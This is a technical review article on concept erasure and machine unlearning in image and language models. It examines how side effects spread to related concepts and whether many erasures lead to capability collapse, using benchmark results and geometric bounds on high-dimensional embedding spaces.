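# Does erasing many concepts from a generative model destroy its other abilities?

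## What concept erasure changes in a model, and what counts as collapse

Concept erasure is the editing of a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a celebrity's face, a painter's style or a hazardous topic. For language models, it is usually called unlearning. The concept to be removed is called the target concept, and any concept the model should keep is a retained concept. Developers train these models on material scraped from the web, which includes copyrighted work and private data, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining without the unwanted material would remove it cleanly but takes a lot of compute. For Stable Diffusion v2, a widely used open image model, it would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*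 (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore edit the trained model's weights, which takes seconds or minutes per concept.

The weights edited to erase a concept also serve everything else the model can do, so erasing one concept can alter the model's response to another. This effect is called interference. A single edit may do little harm, but deletion requests keep coming, and it is unclear whether the total harm grows in proportion to the number of erasures or faster. In the extreme case, the model undergoes capability collapse, a loss of ability on retained or unrelated prompts so large that the outputs become unusable.

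### From a prompt to an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. In training, developers take an image x₀, mix in random noise ε, and train a network to recover the noise from the mixture. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the mixture at step t as

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t falls as t rises, so that the last step is pure noise. The training loss is the distance between ε and the network's prediction Φ(x_t, c, t), where c is the text prompt. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, and ends after a few dozen steps with a picture. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution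 Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*; a decoder turns the result back into pixels at the end.

The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the words into vectors, the text embeddings. Each cross-attention layer then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

The queries Q come from the half-finished image. The keys K are the matrix W_K times the text embeddings, the values V are W_V times the same embeddings, and d is the length of a key. For the prompt "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", the softmax turns the matches between a region's query and each word's key into weights that sum to one. These weights set how much each word's value contributes to that region. Since W_K and W_V are plain matrices acting on a fixed text embedding, they are convenient to edit. If W_V changes so that "Van Gogh" yields the value that "art" used to yield,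 the rest of the network no longer receives the information it needs to paint in Van Gogh's style.

The newer systems SD3.5, FLUX and Infinity pass the text through a narrow transformation layer between the text encoder and the image network. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) edit this layer in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Most experiments on erasing many concepts, however, use the older Stable Diffusion models with cross-attention.

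### Keys and values in a language model

A language model of the transformer type alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and the latter hold about two-thirds of its parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a way of reading them in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constants, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the vector for the text so far and f is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key. Its product with x gives a coefficient, and the layer's output is the sum of the rows of V, the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. One key in the top layer of the model they studied responded to text about television shows, another to text that ends in a time range. In the upper layers the matching values tend to raise the probability of words that follow such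 text.

The store combines many entries for each input rather than keeping each fact in its own entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the knowledge-store view as one interpretation of these layers, not as settled fact. The parallel with image models is also loose, because cross-attention matrices compute new keys and values from each prompt, whereas in these layers the keys and values are the weights themselves. In both cases, though, an edit changes a matrix that many inputs share.

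### The basic operations

One way to erase a concept is to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue its training briefly, until the target produces what a more generic concept produces. This replacement is the anchor. Kumari and colleagues redirect "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" and Van Gogh paintings to "painting". They generate images from anchor prompts, add noise, and minimise

E[ w_t · ‖ Φ(x_t, anchor prompt, t) − Φ(x_t, target prompt, t) ‖ ].

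E is the average over images, prompts, noise and steps, and w_t weights the steps. The first prediction is held fixed, and training moves only the second towards it. Another term preserves ordinary performance on the anchor, which matters because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". A second variant trains the model on mismatched pairs, such as the caption "Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a different cat. Simply increasing the training loss on the target did more harm to neighbouring concepts.

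A closed-form edit skips training and computes the new weights directly. In the notation of Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, it picks the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC*‖² + ‖ΔC₀‖².

- W is the original matrix, for instance the value projection W_V of one cross-attention layer, and Δ is what the edit adds to it.
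- C₁ holds the text embeddings of the targets, one per column.
- C* holds the embeddings of their anchors in the same order.
- C₀ holds the embeddings of the retain set, the finite list of concepts that the edit explicitly protects.
- ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries.

The first term is small when each target gives the output that its anchor used to give. The second is small when the retained concepts give the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero yields

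Δ = W(C* − C₁)C₁ᵀ(C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

provided the inverse exists; practical versions often add a small penalty on the size of Δ. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give an equivalent formula for the edited matrix and report that the computation takes less than a minute.

For a single target c₁ with anchor c*, the formula reduces to Δ = αβᵀ, where α = W(c* − c₁) and β = (c₁c₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹c₁. Interference arises because this change also shifts the output for any other prompt embedding c by α(βᵀc). The shift is always along α, and its strength depends on the overlap between β and c. The retain term pushes that overlap towards zero for the listed concepts and their combinations, but it does not protect other prompts.

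For language models the oldest operation is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the texts to forget. It minimises

L_GA = E[log π(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, and the average runs over the forget set. This loss has no floor: as the probability goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the push does not fade once an example is gone, so the weights keep moving. Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimises

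L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)].

Here π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant, unrelated to the vector above. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, a text at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression that the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than dimensions and that the examples barely overlap, which makes the problem easier than it is in a real language model.

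Both losses are usually combined with a retain term, which either trains the model normally on texts to keep or penalizes it for departing from the original model's predictions on those texts. In their survey of the field, *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress its expression. They cite growing evidence that the first kind often behaves like the second. Side effects on other abilities depend less on this distinction than on how broadly the edit changes the model.

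### All at once, one after another, or separately

A developer can erase several concepts simultaneously, sequentially or independently. Simultaneous erasure removes them all in one operation on the original model. Sequential erasure removes them one at a time, with each edit building on the previous ones. Independent erasure removes each concept from a separate copy of the original, and the developer may then merge the copies.

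A toy model shows that these operations differ even when the targets are the same. Each concept is a pair of numbers, and the model's output is the dot product of that pair with W = (1, 0.5). Celebrity A is (1, 0), celebrity B is (0.6, 0.8), and a retained actor R is (0, 1). A and B both give an output of 1, and R gives 0.5. Erasing a celebrity means making the smallest change to W that brings its output to 0, the anchor's value, with no retain set.

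| Procedure | Output for A | Output for B | Output for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Simultaneous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential, A then B | −0.24 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Sequential, B then A | 0 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Independent, changes added | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Independent, changes averaged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The simultaneous edit moves each target exactly onto its anchor, but it flattens R because the two targets use up both available dimensions. In the sequential runs, the second edit moves the first target away from its anchor, and how far R moves depends on the order of the edits. Adding the independent changes overshoots because A and B overlap, so the sum counts the shared part twice. Averaging the changes leaves a fifth of each celebrity in place. Real models have many more dimensions (1,024 for the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion v2.1), so two edits need not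 have such drastic effects.

With simultaneous erasure, the developer has to start again from the original model and redo every earlier erasure whenever a new request arrives.

### What the experiments measure

Target accuracy is the share of images from target prompts in which a classifier still recognises the target, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues report its complement as unlearning accuracy. Neither figure is enough to judge erasure on its own, because a model that outputs only noise would also score well. Retention accuracy is the share of images from retained prompts in which the classifier recognises the concept named in the prompt. In-domain retention covers concepts of the same kind as the target, such as other styles when the target is a style, and cross-domain retention covers the rest, such as cats and towers.

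The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP is a network that maps images and text into one space, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A higher score is better on retained and unrelated prompts. Erasure should lower the score on target prompts, but *SPEED* (2025), which introduces a closed-form method, warns that further falls after a successful erasure usually come with damage to retained concepts. Absolute scores are hard to compare between papers. On captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 31.32 in tests by Gandikota and colleagues and 26.52 in tests by Wu and colleagues.

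FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images rather than an image and a text. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower means closer, but closer to what depends on the paper. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares generated images with real COCO photographs. *TRCE* (2025) and Wu and colleagues compare them with images from the unedited model. Under the first convention even an untouched model scores well above zero (14.49 in the table of Gandikota and colleagues), and an edit can lower the number. Under the second the untouched model scores exactly 0 in the tables of Wu and colleagues, and any change raises the number, harmless or not. A score of 46 would be a steep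 decline from 14.49, yet the best-preserved celebrity model of Wu and colleagues scores 46.2 with a nearly unchanged CLIP score. The two kinds of FID cannot share an axis.

FID also depends on sample size. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), the same unedited model scores 115.27 on 480 images and 21.32 on 10,000. FID's recognition network learned its features from ImageNet, a photo collection sorted into object classes, and *Erasing with Precision* (2025) points out that this makes FID a poor measure for prompts unlike COCO's. Some studies add LPIPS, which measures the perceptual distance between two images made from the same prompt and starting noise.

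The common test of general ability in language models is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Experiments on TOFU, a set of invented author biographies, use two other measures. Forget quality is the p-value of a test of whether the edited model differs from one trained without the deleted texts, and values above 0.05 count as meaningful forgetting. Model utility summarises performance on everything else. Parameter drift, the distance between the edited and original weights, is a suspected cause of lost ability rather than a measure of it.

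Collapse has no agreed cut-off on any of these scales. Its signs are retention near zero, exam scores no better than guessing, images of pure noise, or gibberish text. These indicate collapse only when they occur on retained or unrelated prompts, since ruined output for a target concept may just mean it was erased clumsily.

### The shape of the loss

Let L(N) be the performance a model loses on a fixed set of retained prompts after N erasures, and let a target's single loss be the performance lost when a developer erases only that target from a fresh copy. Suppose erasing any one of ten targets alone lowers accuracy by half a point, so that the single losses add up to five points. If L(10) is more than five points, damage has grown faster than the number of erasures.

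If erasing all ten together also lowers the score by about five points, the loss is proportional, and each further erasure does as much damage as the last. If the total is two points, the loss is saturating, meaning the edits overlap and later ones mostly damage what earlier ones had already damaged. If the total is twenty points and each erasure does more damage than the one before, the loss is accelerating. A threshold loss stays close to zero up to some number of erasures and then rises abruptly. Accelerating and threshold losses both end above the sum of the single losses, so distinguishing them requires measurements at many values of N. For example, the image-quality scores of Gandikota and colleagues are nearly flat up to 100 erasures and terrible at 500, but they measured nothing in between, so a steep smooth curve would also fit.

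Two features of the measures can distort the shape of a curve. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so every curve flattens once a model is ruined, and that flattening is not evidence of how the edits interact. Squaring also bends a curve. Wu and colleagues measure the displacement of an output by its squared length, which splits into N terms for the single edits and about N² cross terms for pairs of edits. The squared length grows as N² if all N displacements are equal, and as N if they are perpendicular. The distance itself grows as N in the first case and as the square root of N in the second. A count of cross terms therefore shows that edits can reinforce one another, but the loss in usable output has to be measured separately.

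### Two explanations

The geometric explanation attributes the loss to how a model represents concepts. Embeddings of related concepts lie close together, and a matrix sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs, so an edit that moves one concept tends to move its neighbours too. As the developer erases more concepts, fewer directions remain in which an edit can move a target without affecting anything else. The limit depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions along which the concepts really vary, which may be far below the nominal 1,024 or so. The simultaneous row of the toy example shows the extreme case, in which no free direction is left. On this account, the loss depends on how many concepts the developer erases and how similar they are to one another and to what should survive. The order of the edits and the size of the training steps should matter little, and any method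 that erases the same targets equally well should run into the same limit.

The optimization explanation puts the cause in the procedure. Each edit moves the weights, and a chain of edits may carry them much further from the original than the task requires. Lee and colleagues give the argument in the form of a bound. With θ₀ the original weights, θ the edited ones, L the loss on retained concepts, and g and H its slope and curvature at θ₀,

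|L(θ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖ + ½‖H‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

up to higher-order terms. Small drift therefore guarantees small loss, although large drift does not guarantee a large one, because the weights may move in directions that do no harm. This account allows number and similarity to matter, but it predicts that the same targets will cost more or less depending on the order of the edits, the step size and the method. An experiment can separate the two accounts by holding the list of targets and the depth of erasure fixed and varying only the procedure: if the loss on retained concepts stays put, that favours geometry, and if it moves, the procedure is at least part of the cause.

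## How far the damage from one erasure reaches

Removing "cat" from an image model might also spoil its lynxes and tigers while leaving its houses alone. If harm fades with distance in this way, each erasure has a damage radius, the distance from the target beyond which the model works as well as before. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure such fading with a curve. For an original model θ, an edited model θ′ and a target c, they compute

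R(x) = average of U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) over concepts c′ at distance x from c,

where U is a score such as accuracy. The radius is the x at which R(x) comes down to about zero. A fixed radius would allow a simple estimate of how many erasures it takes to cover the space of concepts. For that estimate to work, the radius would have to hold across targets and methods, and the losses would have to depend on little besides distance.

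### Neighbours, pairs and bystanders

*Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts chosen for their relation to a concept to be erased (the target). Some look like the target (lynx for cat), some are artists with a similar style (Cézanne for Van Gogh), some belong to the same broader category (guppy for goldfish), and some appear with it in common phrases (key for lock). The team erased each target from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used CLIP to check whether images of the related concepts still showed what the prompt named.

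The comparison covers five methods. UCE is Gandikota and colleagues' closed-form edit, and ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the target concept. Receler adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer. MACE trains a small module for each concept and merges it into the weights. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back. The table gives percentage accuracy on the related concepts.

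| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

Receler cut accuracy on concepts in the same wider category as the erased one from 92.1% to 36.7%. Erasure can also damage related concepts that look different. Erasing "lock" cut accuracy on "key" from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method. UCE did the least harm, partly because it erased less. CLIP still recognised 41.8% of the similar-object targets after UCE's erasure, against 8.1% after Receler's.

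Accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the damage UCE does. After UCE erased "cat", a score that is higher when images have fewer visible distortions fell from 87.7 to 72.4, about the same drop as with MACE or AdvUnlearn. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts and preferred the quality of the unedited model's images to that of UCE's.

The unrelated prompts "house" and "hot air balloon" stayed at 100% with every method, whether the target was a cat, a goat or a seal. However, these are only two objects, and both are easy to draw.

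*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested distant concepts far more widely. Its Side Effect Evaluation benchmark groups 79 everyday objects under 11 parent categories such as "vehicle". A prompt can also give the object's size, colour and material, each of which has three possible values or can be left out. This makes 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Erasing "car" should also remove "red car" but leave everything outside that branch intact. With six methods, CLIP accuracy outside the branch fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%.

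Objects closer to the erased one lost more accuracy. Erasing "cup", for instance, cut accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47% with the four methods reported for this pair. But losses among neighbours cannot explain the whole average drop. If erasing "cup" had wiped out all six other kitchen objects and nothing else, average accuracy over the 78 remaining objects would have fallen by only about seven points.

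The most likely reason for the conflict with EraseBench is the prompts, since 63 of the 64 prompts for each object include at least one attribute. With every method shown, the model failed to produce a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased, and a green handbag after "green broccoli" was erased. In these cases, the edit may have damaged the model's ability to produce the colour, or to apply it to an object, more than its ability to produce a chair or a handbag. Neither explanation fits another example, in which the models struggled with "red clock" after "large bed" was erased.

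The same edits can harm a concept outside the target, such as a clock when the target is a bed, but they often failed to remove specific kinds of the target itself. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars, still produced a recognisable vehicle in 92% to 95% of cases, almost as often as before. In nine of the eleven categories, the figure stayed at 75% or more with every method.

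### How the anchor changes the damage

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how each erasure affected 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments. They redirected each target to an empty prompt, generated 500 images per concept, and counted how often an image classifier ranked the correct label in its top five. Large drops occurred mostly within the target's own group.

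They then kept the target fixed and tried seven anchors. Redirecting "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to a synonym did the least harm but also erased it least. An unrelated anchor did about as much damage as the empty prompt, and the parent concept "dog" still damaged the model's ability to generate other dogs. Among the anchors that erased the target well, a sibling such as "Clumber spaniel" preserved other concepts best. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on ten targets, varying only the anchor. Distant anchors caused the most damage, both near the target and across a broad pool of other concepts, and siblings again gave the best balance between erasure and preservation.

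The closed-form edit for a single target suggests why. It shifts the output for any other prompt by α(βᵀc), where only α, the gap between the anchor's output and the target's, depends on the anchor. An anchor whose output is further from the target's therefore makes every concept's shift larger but does not change their order, so the nearest concepts are still the worst affected. Fine-tuning does not have to follow this formula, but the experiments show a similar pattern. They also suggest that the EraseBench losses are on the high side, because Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt for every method that needed an anchor.

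Bui and colleagues turned the finding into a method, Adaptive Guided Erasure. At each training step, it searches for a blend of concepts that the edit disturbs most but whose output differs from the target's. It uses that blend as the anchor and trains the model to preserve it. In a test with ten object classes, they erased five at once and measured the other five. The classifier recognised 95.6% of the retained objects, compared with 97.6% before the edit and 79.9% with the next-best method. Both methods erased the same targets about equally well (95.7% and 96.1%), so the 16-point gap in retention must come from the procedure.

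### Why the damaged region is not a ball

In the simplest case, all embeddings have the same length, there is no retain set, and the developer makes the smallest change that works. β then points along the target, so a concept's shift depends only on its angle to the target, and the concepts with large shifts form a round region around the target. With a retain set, the region is no longer centred on the target, and an unlisted concept that lies along β can shift more than the target.

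The measured losses are even less regular. When Amara and colleagues erased "goat" with UCE, accuracy on "sheep" fell from 99% to 37%, while accuracy on "Nubian goat", a goat breed, fell only from 98% to 70%. AdvUnlearn left sheep at 95% but cut Nubian goats to 33%. The two methods harmed these animals in opposite orders, so the harm can't depend only on distance from "goat". Bui and colleagues also found that erasing concept A can hurt concept B more than erasing B hurts A. Distance is the same in both directions, so a rule based on distance would at least need a separate radius for each concept.

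Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measure the overlap between concepts instead of the distance. They record the activity of one cross-attention layer for many prompts about a concept, which gives a cloud of points. They estimate the overlap coefficient κ as the share of the target concept's points that lie close to a point from any neighbouring concept. It is 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". Having more neighbours does not explain the difference, since "horse" scores 0.81 with seven neighbours, only one more than "castle".

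From this they derive a lower limit on side effects,

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here γ is the average displacement of activity on other concepts' prompts, ε is the highest probability, across all prompts, of still producing the target, and L measures how sharply the output responds to changes in activity. The argument is that erasure must move every point in the target's cloud, including the points it shares with other concepts. Extending this to an average over all other prompts requires a further regularity assumption, because κ is a share of the target's cloud. For example, "dog" may overlap almost completely with "puppy" and "labrador", but those make up a small part of everything a model can draw.

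The experiments support a limit on how thoroughly a method can erase a concept without damaging its neighbours. None of the thirteen methods averaged above 90% erasure while keeping neighbours above 80, where the unedited model scores 100. With STEREO, an aggressive method trained against prompts that revive the erased concept, neighbours of "castle" scored 32 and neighbours of "dog" scored 1.8.

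Still, in much of the data, the method mattered more than the overlap. Among the four methods with more than 99% erasure, neighbour scores ranged from 18 to 72. When Wang and colleagues tried four methods on five further targets, the average neighbour score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as the overlap (κ) rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The overlap also varies between models. For "castle", it is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the larger SDXL.

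In language models, too, how far the damage reaches depends on the erasure method. Rinberg and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B from which eight methods had removed knowledge of hazardous biology, using 352,961 questions at graded distances from that material. For most methods, losses were largest near the target and faded with distance, but GradDiff and TAR caused large losses at every distance. For each method, the losses at each distance were nearly the same on the other base models tested.

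Differences in distance also mean little among topics far from the erased concept. Human judges could reliably tell a near topic from a distant one, but when both were far away, they did no better than chance at picking the closer one.

### Losses with no location

In the experiments of Bui and colleagues, every erasure damaged two of the 25 concepts, "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe", even when the erased concept was "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh". The unedited model already drew both poorly, with recognition rates of roughly 60% to 80%, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". How poorly the model draws a concept seems to matter more than how closely it is related to the erased one. An edit may slightly disturb every concept, but only those the model could barely draw then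 fail. Prompts such as "house", which the model draws well, cannot reveal this disturbance.

Other harms depend on what else the prompt contains. Saha and colleagues prompted models for an erased object with an attribute next to a retained object, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of cases, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. After "bench" was erased, attention for the word "wooden" moved onto the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. Because cross-attention weights sum to one, other words must gain whatever weight "bench" loses. That would explain why the attribute moves to the other object even when the two objects are not similar.

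In *Erasure or Erosion*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) report the clearest loss of a general skill. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with sixteen methods and tested harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". On GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt lists, the unedited model scored 92.5% for one object and 35.1% for two. After an adversarially trained edit (ADV), it scored 93.1% for one object and 19.9% for two. FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48, so checking just FID and single-object prompts would have missed the damage.

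A second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, scores each skill separately. Averaged over all methods, scores fell by 29% for assigning colours, 26% for textures and 10% for shapes. The score for placing objects left, right, above or below one another fell by 41%, from a baseline of only 0.117 out of 1. Three very destructive methods pull these averages down. After erasure with two of them, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, models drew even a single object correctly in only about 5% of images. This capability collapse followed just one erasure, so crowding among many erased concepts cannot have caused it.

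Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between strong erasure and composition, but their results include exceptions. ACE removed nudity for 99.5% of the test prompts and matched the unedited model's average on both benchmarks. The milder version of ResAlign removed it for 100% of the prompts and lost 2.8% on the second benchmark.

Harm near the target does not predict harm to composition either. On prompts near the target, rewritten to drop the nudity ("a man" instead of "a naked man"), ACE lost 14.7% of the original score and Receler lost 4.0%. On prompts for two objects, which test composition, ACE lost 2.2% and Receler lost 26.6%.

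## How many erasures fit in a high-dimensional space

The concepts damaged by a single erasure form an irregular region around the target, but treating that region as a ball lets us calculate how crowded the space becomes. In this model, each erasure ruins every concept whose embedding lies within a fixed angle θ of the target's and leaves the rest intact. Only angles matter, so we can scale all embeddings to length 1. They then lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and each erasure ruins a round cap of its surface centered on the target.

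The covering number is the smallest number of such caps that can cover the whole sphere, and the packing number is the largest number that can fit on it without overlapping. If a few dozen caps covered the sphere, crowding alone could explain the collapse of a model's other abilities.

### Covering the sphere with damaged caps

The share of the surface that one cap takes up is

V(θ) = ∫₀^θ (sin t)^(d−2) dt / ∫₀^π (sin t)^(d−2) dt,

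as Razeghi (2026) writes it in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*. The integrand is proportional to the size of the ring at angle t from the cap's centre. When d is large, (sin t)^(d−2) is tiny except near 90°, so nearly all of the surface lies almost at a right angle to the centre.

Substituting sin t = s · sin θ turns the upper integral into

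(sin θ)^(d−1) · ∫₀¹ s^(d−2) / √(1 − s² sin²θ) ds.

The remaining integral grows with θ, and at 90° it equals half of the lower integral. For any θ up to 90°, therefore,

V(θ) ≤ ½ · (sin θ)^(d−1).

If θ = 60°, an erasure ruins every concept whose cosine similarity to the target is at least 0.5. Covering the sphere takes at least 1/V(θ) caps. The table gives this minimum from the simple bound and from the exact integral.

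| Dimensions | Minimum number of caps, simple bound | Minimum number of caps, exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 30.8 | 95.3 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 10,700 |
| 768 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁴⁹ |

The true numbers are even higher, because round caps cannot cover a sphere without overlapping. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses text embeddings with 768 dimensions. In that many dimensions, one cap covers less than 10⁻⁴⁸ of the sphere's surface, so even thousands of caps cover a negligible fraction of it.

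The result is very sensitive to the angle. In 50 dimensions, widening the caps from 60° to 70° cuts the simple bound from 2,300 to 42. In 768 dimensions, the caps cover little of the surface until the angle is close to 90°. At 85°, where a cosine of 0.09 is enough to ruin a concept, one cap covers about 0.8% of the surface, and 100 randomly placed caps cover more than half of it.

For random placement the average coverage is easy to work out. If each cap has share p, a given point escapes one cap with probability 1 − p and escapes N independent caps with probability (1 − p)^N. On average, N caps cover

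1 − (1 − p)^N

of the sphere. In 20 dimensions, where a 60° cap takes 1.05%, the first 96 caps cover 64% and the next 96 raise this only to 87%. Covering therefore produces a saturating loss. It can ruin a model, but it can't leave the model almost intact for fifty erasures and then wreck it in the next ten.

That conclusion assumes that each cap ruins every concept inside it and leaves the rest unharmed. If instead each cap covers 1% of the surface and a concept fails only after five caps have landed on it, 100 random erasures ruin about 0.3% of concepts, 500 ruin 56% and 1,000 ruin 97%. The loss then does accelerate at first, because small amounts of damage to the same concept add up. How they add up depends on how the developer chains the edits.

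### Packing nearly orthogonal directions

Packing is harder to pin down than covering. Let A(ψ) be the largest number of directions that are all at least an angle ψ apart. Razeghi proves that

1/V(ψ) ≤ A(ψ) ≤ 1/V(ψ/2).

If no further direction fits, every point on the sphere is within ψ of a direction already placed. Caps of radius ψ centered on the directions therefore cover the sphere, so there must be at least 1/V(ψ) directions. Caps of half that radius do not overlap, so there can be at most 1/V(ψ/2). For ψ = 60° in 20 dimensions, the number of directions that fit is between 96 and about 5 million.

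What matters more for erasure is how many directions can be nearly orthogonal. A closed-form edit for one target shifts another concept c in proportion to βᵀc, so small cosines mean small side effects. The chance that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±ε is twice the share of a cap whose edge lies at cosine ε. By the bound above, that is at most (1 − ε²)^((d−1)/2), or roughly exp(−dε²/2). There are about N²/2 pairs among N directions. Adding up the chances for all pairs, as Razeghi does for faces, gives at most

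½ · N² · exp(−dε²/2).

At N = exp(dε²/4) this comes to about one half, so the odds are about even or better that every pair stays within ε.

With d = 768 and ε = 0.2, about 2,160 directions fit, nearly three times the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.3, 32 million fit. Language models may use the same room to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In 50 dimensions there is no such guarantee for ε = 0.2, and about 16% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.2 in magnitude.

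Small overlaps can still add up when there are many targets. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/d, so a retained concept's squared cosines with N random targets sum to about N/d. For 100 targets, this sum is 0.13 in 768 dimensions but 2 in 50.

A cleverer choice of directions cannot remove all overlap once N exceeds d. The Welch bound says how much must remain. Put the cosines of all pairs into an N × N matrix. It has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all squared cosines in the matrix, N of which are the 1s on the diagonal. Spreading the rest over the N(N − 1) other entries gives

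average cos² ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

When N erased directions share a d-dimensional space and N is greater than d, the largest cosine between any two, in absolute value, must be at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). For 2,000 directions, this minimum is 0.028 in 768 dimensions, 0.14 in 50 and 0.32 in 10. As N grows, it levels off at 1/√d, so the unavoidable overlap per pair does not keep rising with each erasure.

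### The budget of orthogonal directions

Far fewer directions can be exactly orthogonal than nearly orthogonal, since d dimensions hold only d exactly orthogonal directions. Some methods erase a concept by removing every direction that carries it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns a concept with k possible values a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. It reports that a single direction held a large share of the information about verbal number in English (whether a verb is singular or plural). A developer who removes r separate directions per concept uses up the space after d/r concepts. With 768 dimensions, that is 768 concepts at one direction each, or 192 at four.

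Closed-form edits face a similar budget without flattening anything. To move N targets exactly onto their anchors and leave m retained concepts exactly as they were, the change Δ must satisfy

ΔC₁ = W(C* − C₁) and ΔC₀ = 0.

A solution is guaranteed if the N + m embeddings are linearly independent, which requires N + m ≤ d. In 768 dimensions, erasing 100 targets leaves room to protect at most 668 other embeddings exactly. Beyond that, the least-squares formula generally erases the targets less completely or disturbs concepts in the retain set. A prompt of several words uses several embeddings, so fewer than 768 concepts can use up all the dimensions.

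Most retained concepts are not on any list. If a developer removes k random directions from a d-dimensional space, a concept in a random direction keeps on average a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length, so its length shrinks to about √(1 − k/d) of the original. In 768 dimensions, 93% of the length is left after 100 directions, 71% after 384 and 30% after 700. Unlike with covering, the loss accelerates, but it becomes steep only when nearly all the directions have been removed. If the concepts occupy just 50 dimensions, and the removed directions lie among those 50, 45% is left after 40 directions and nothing after 50.

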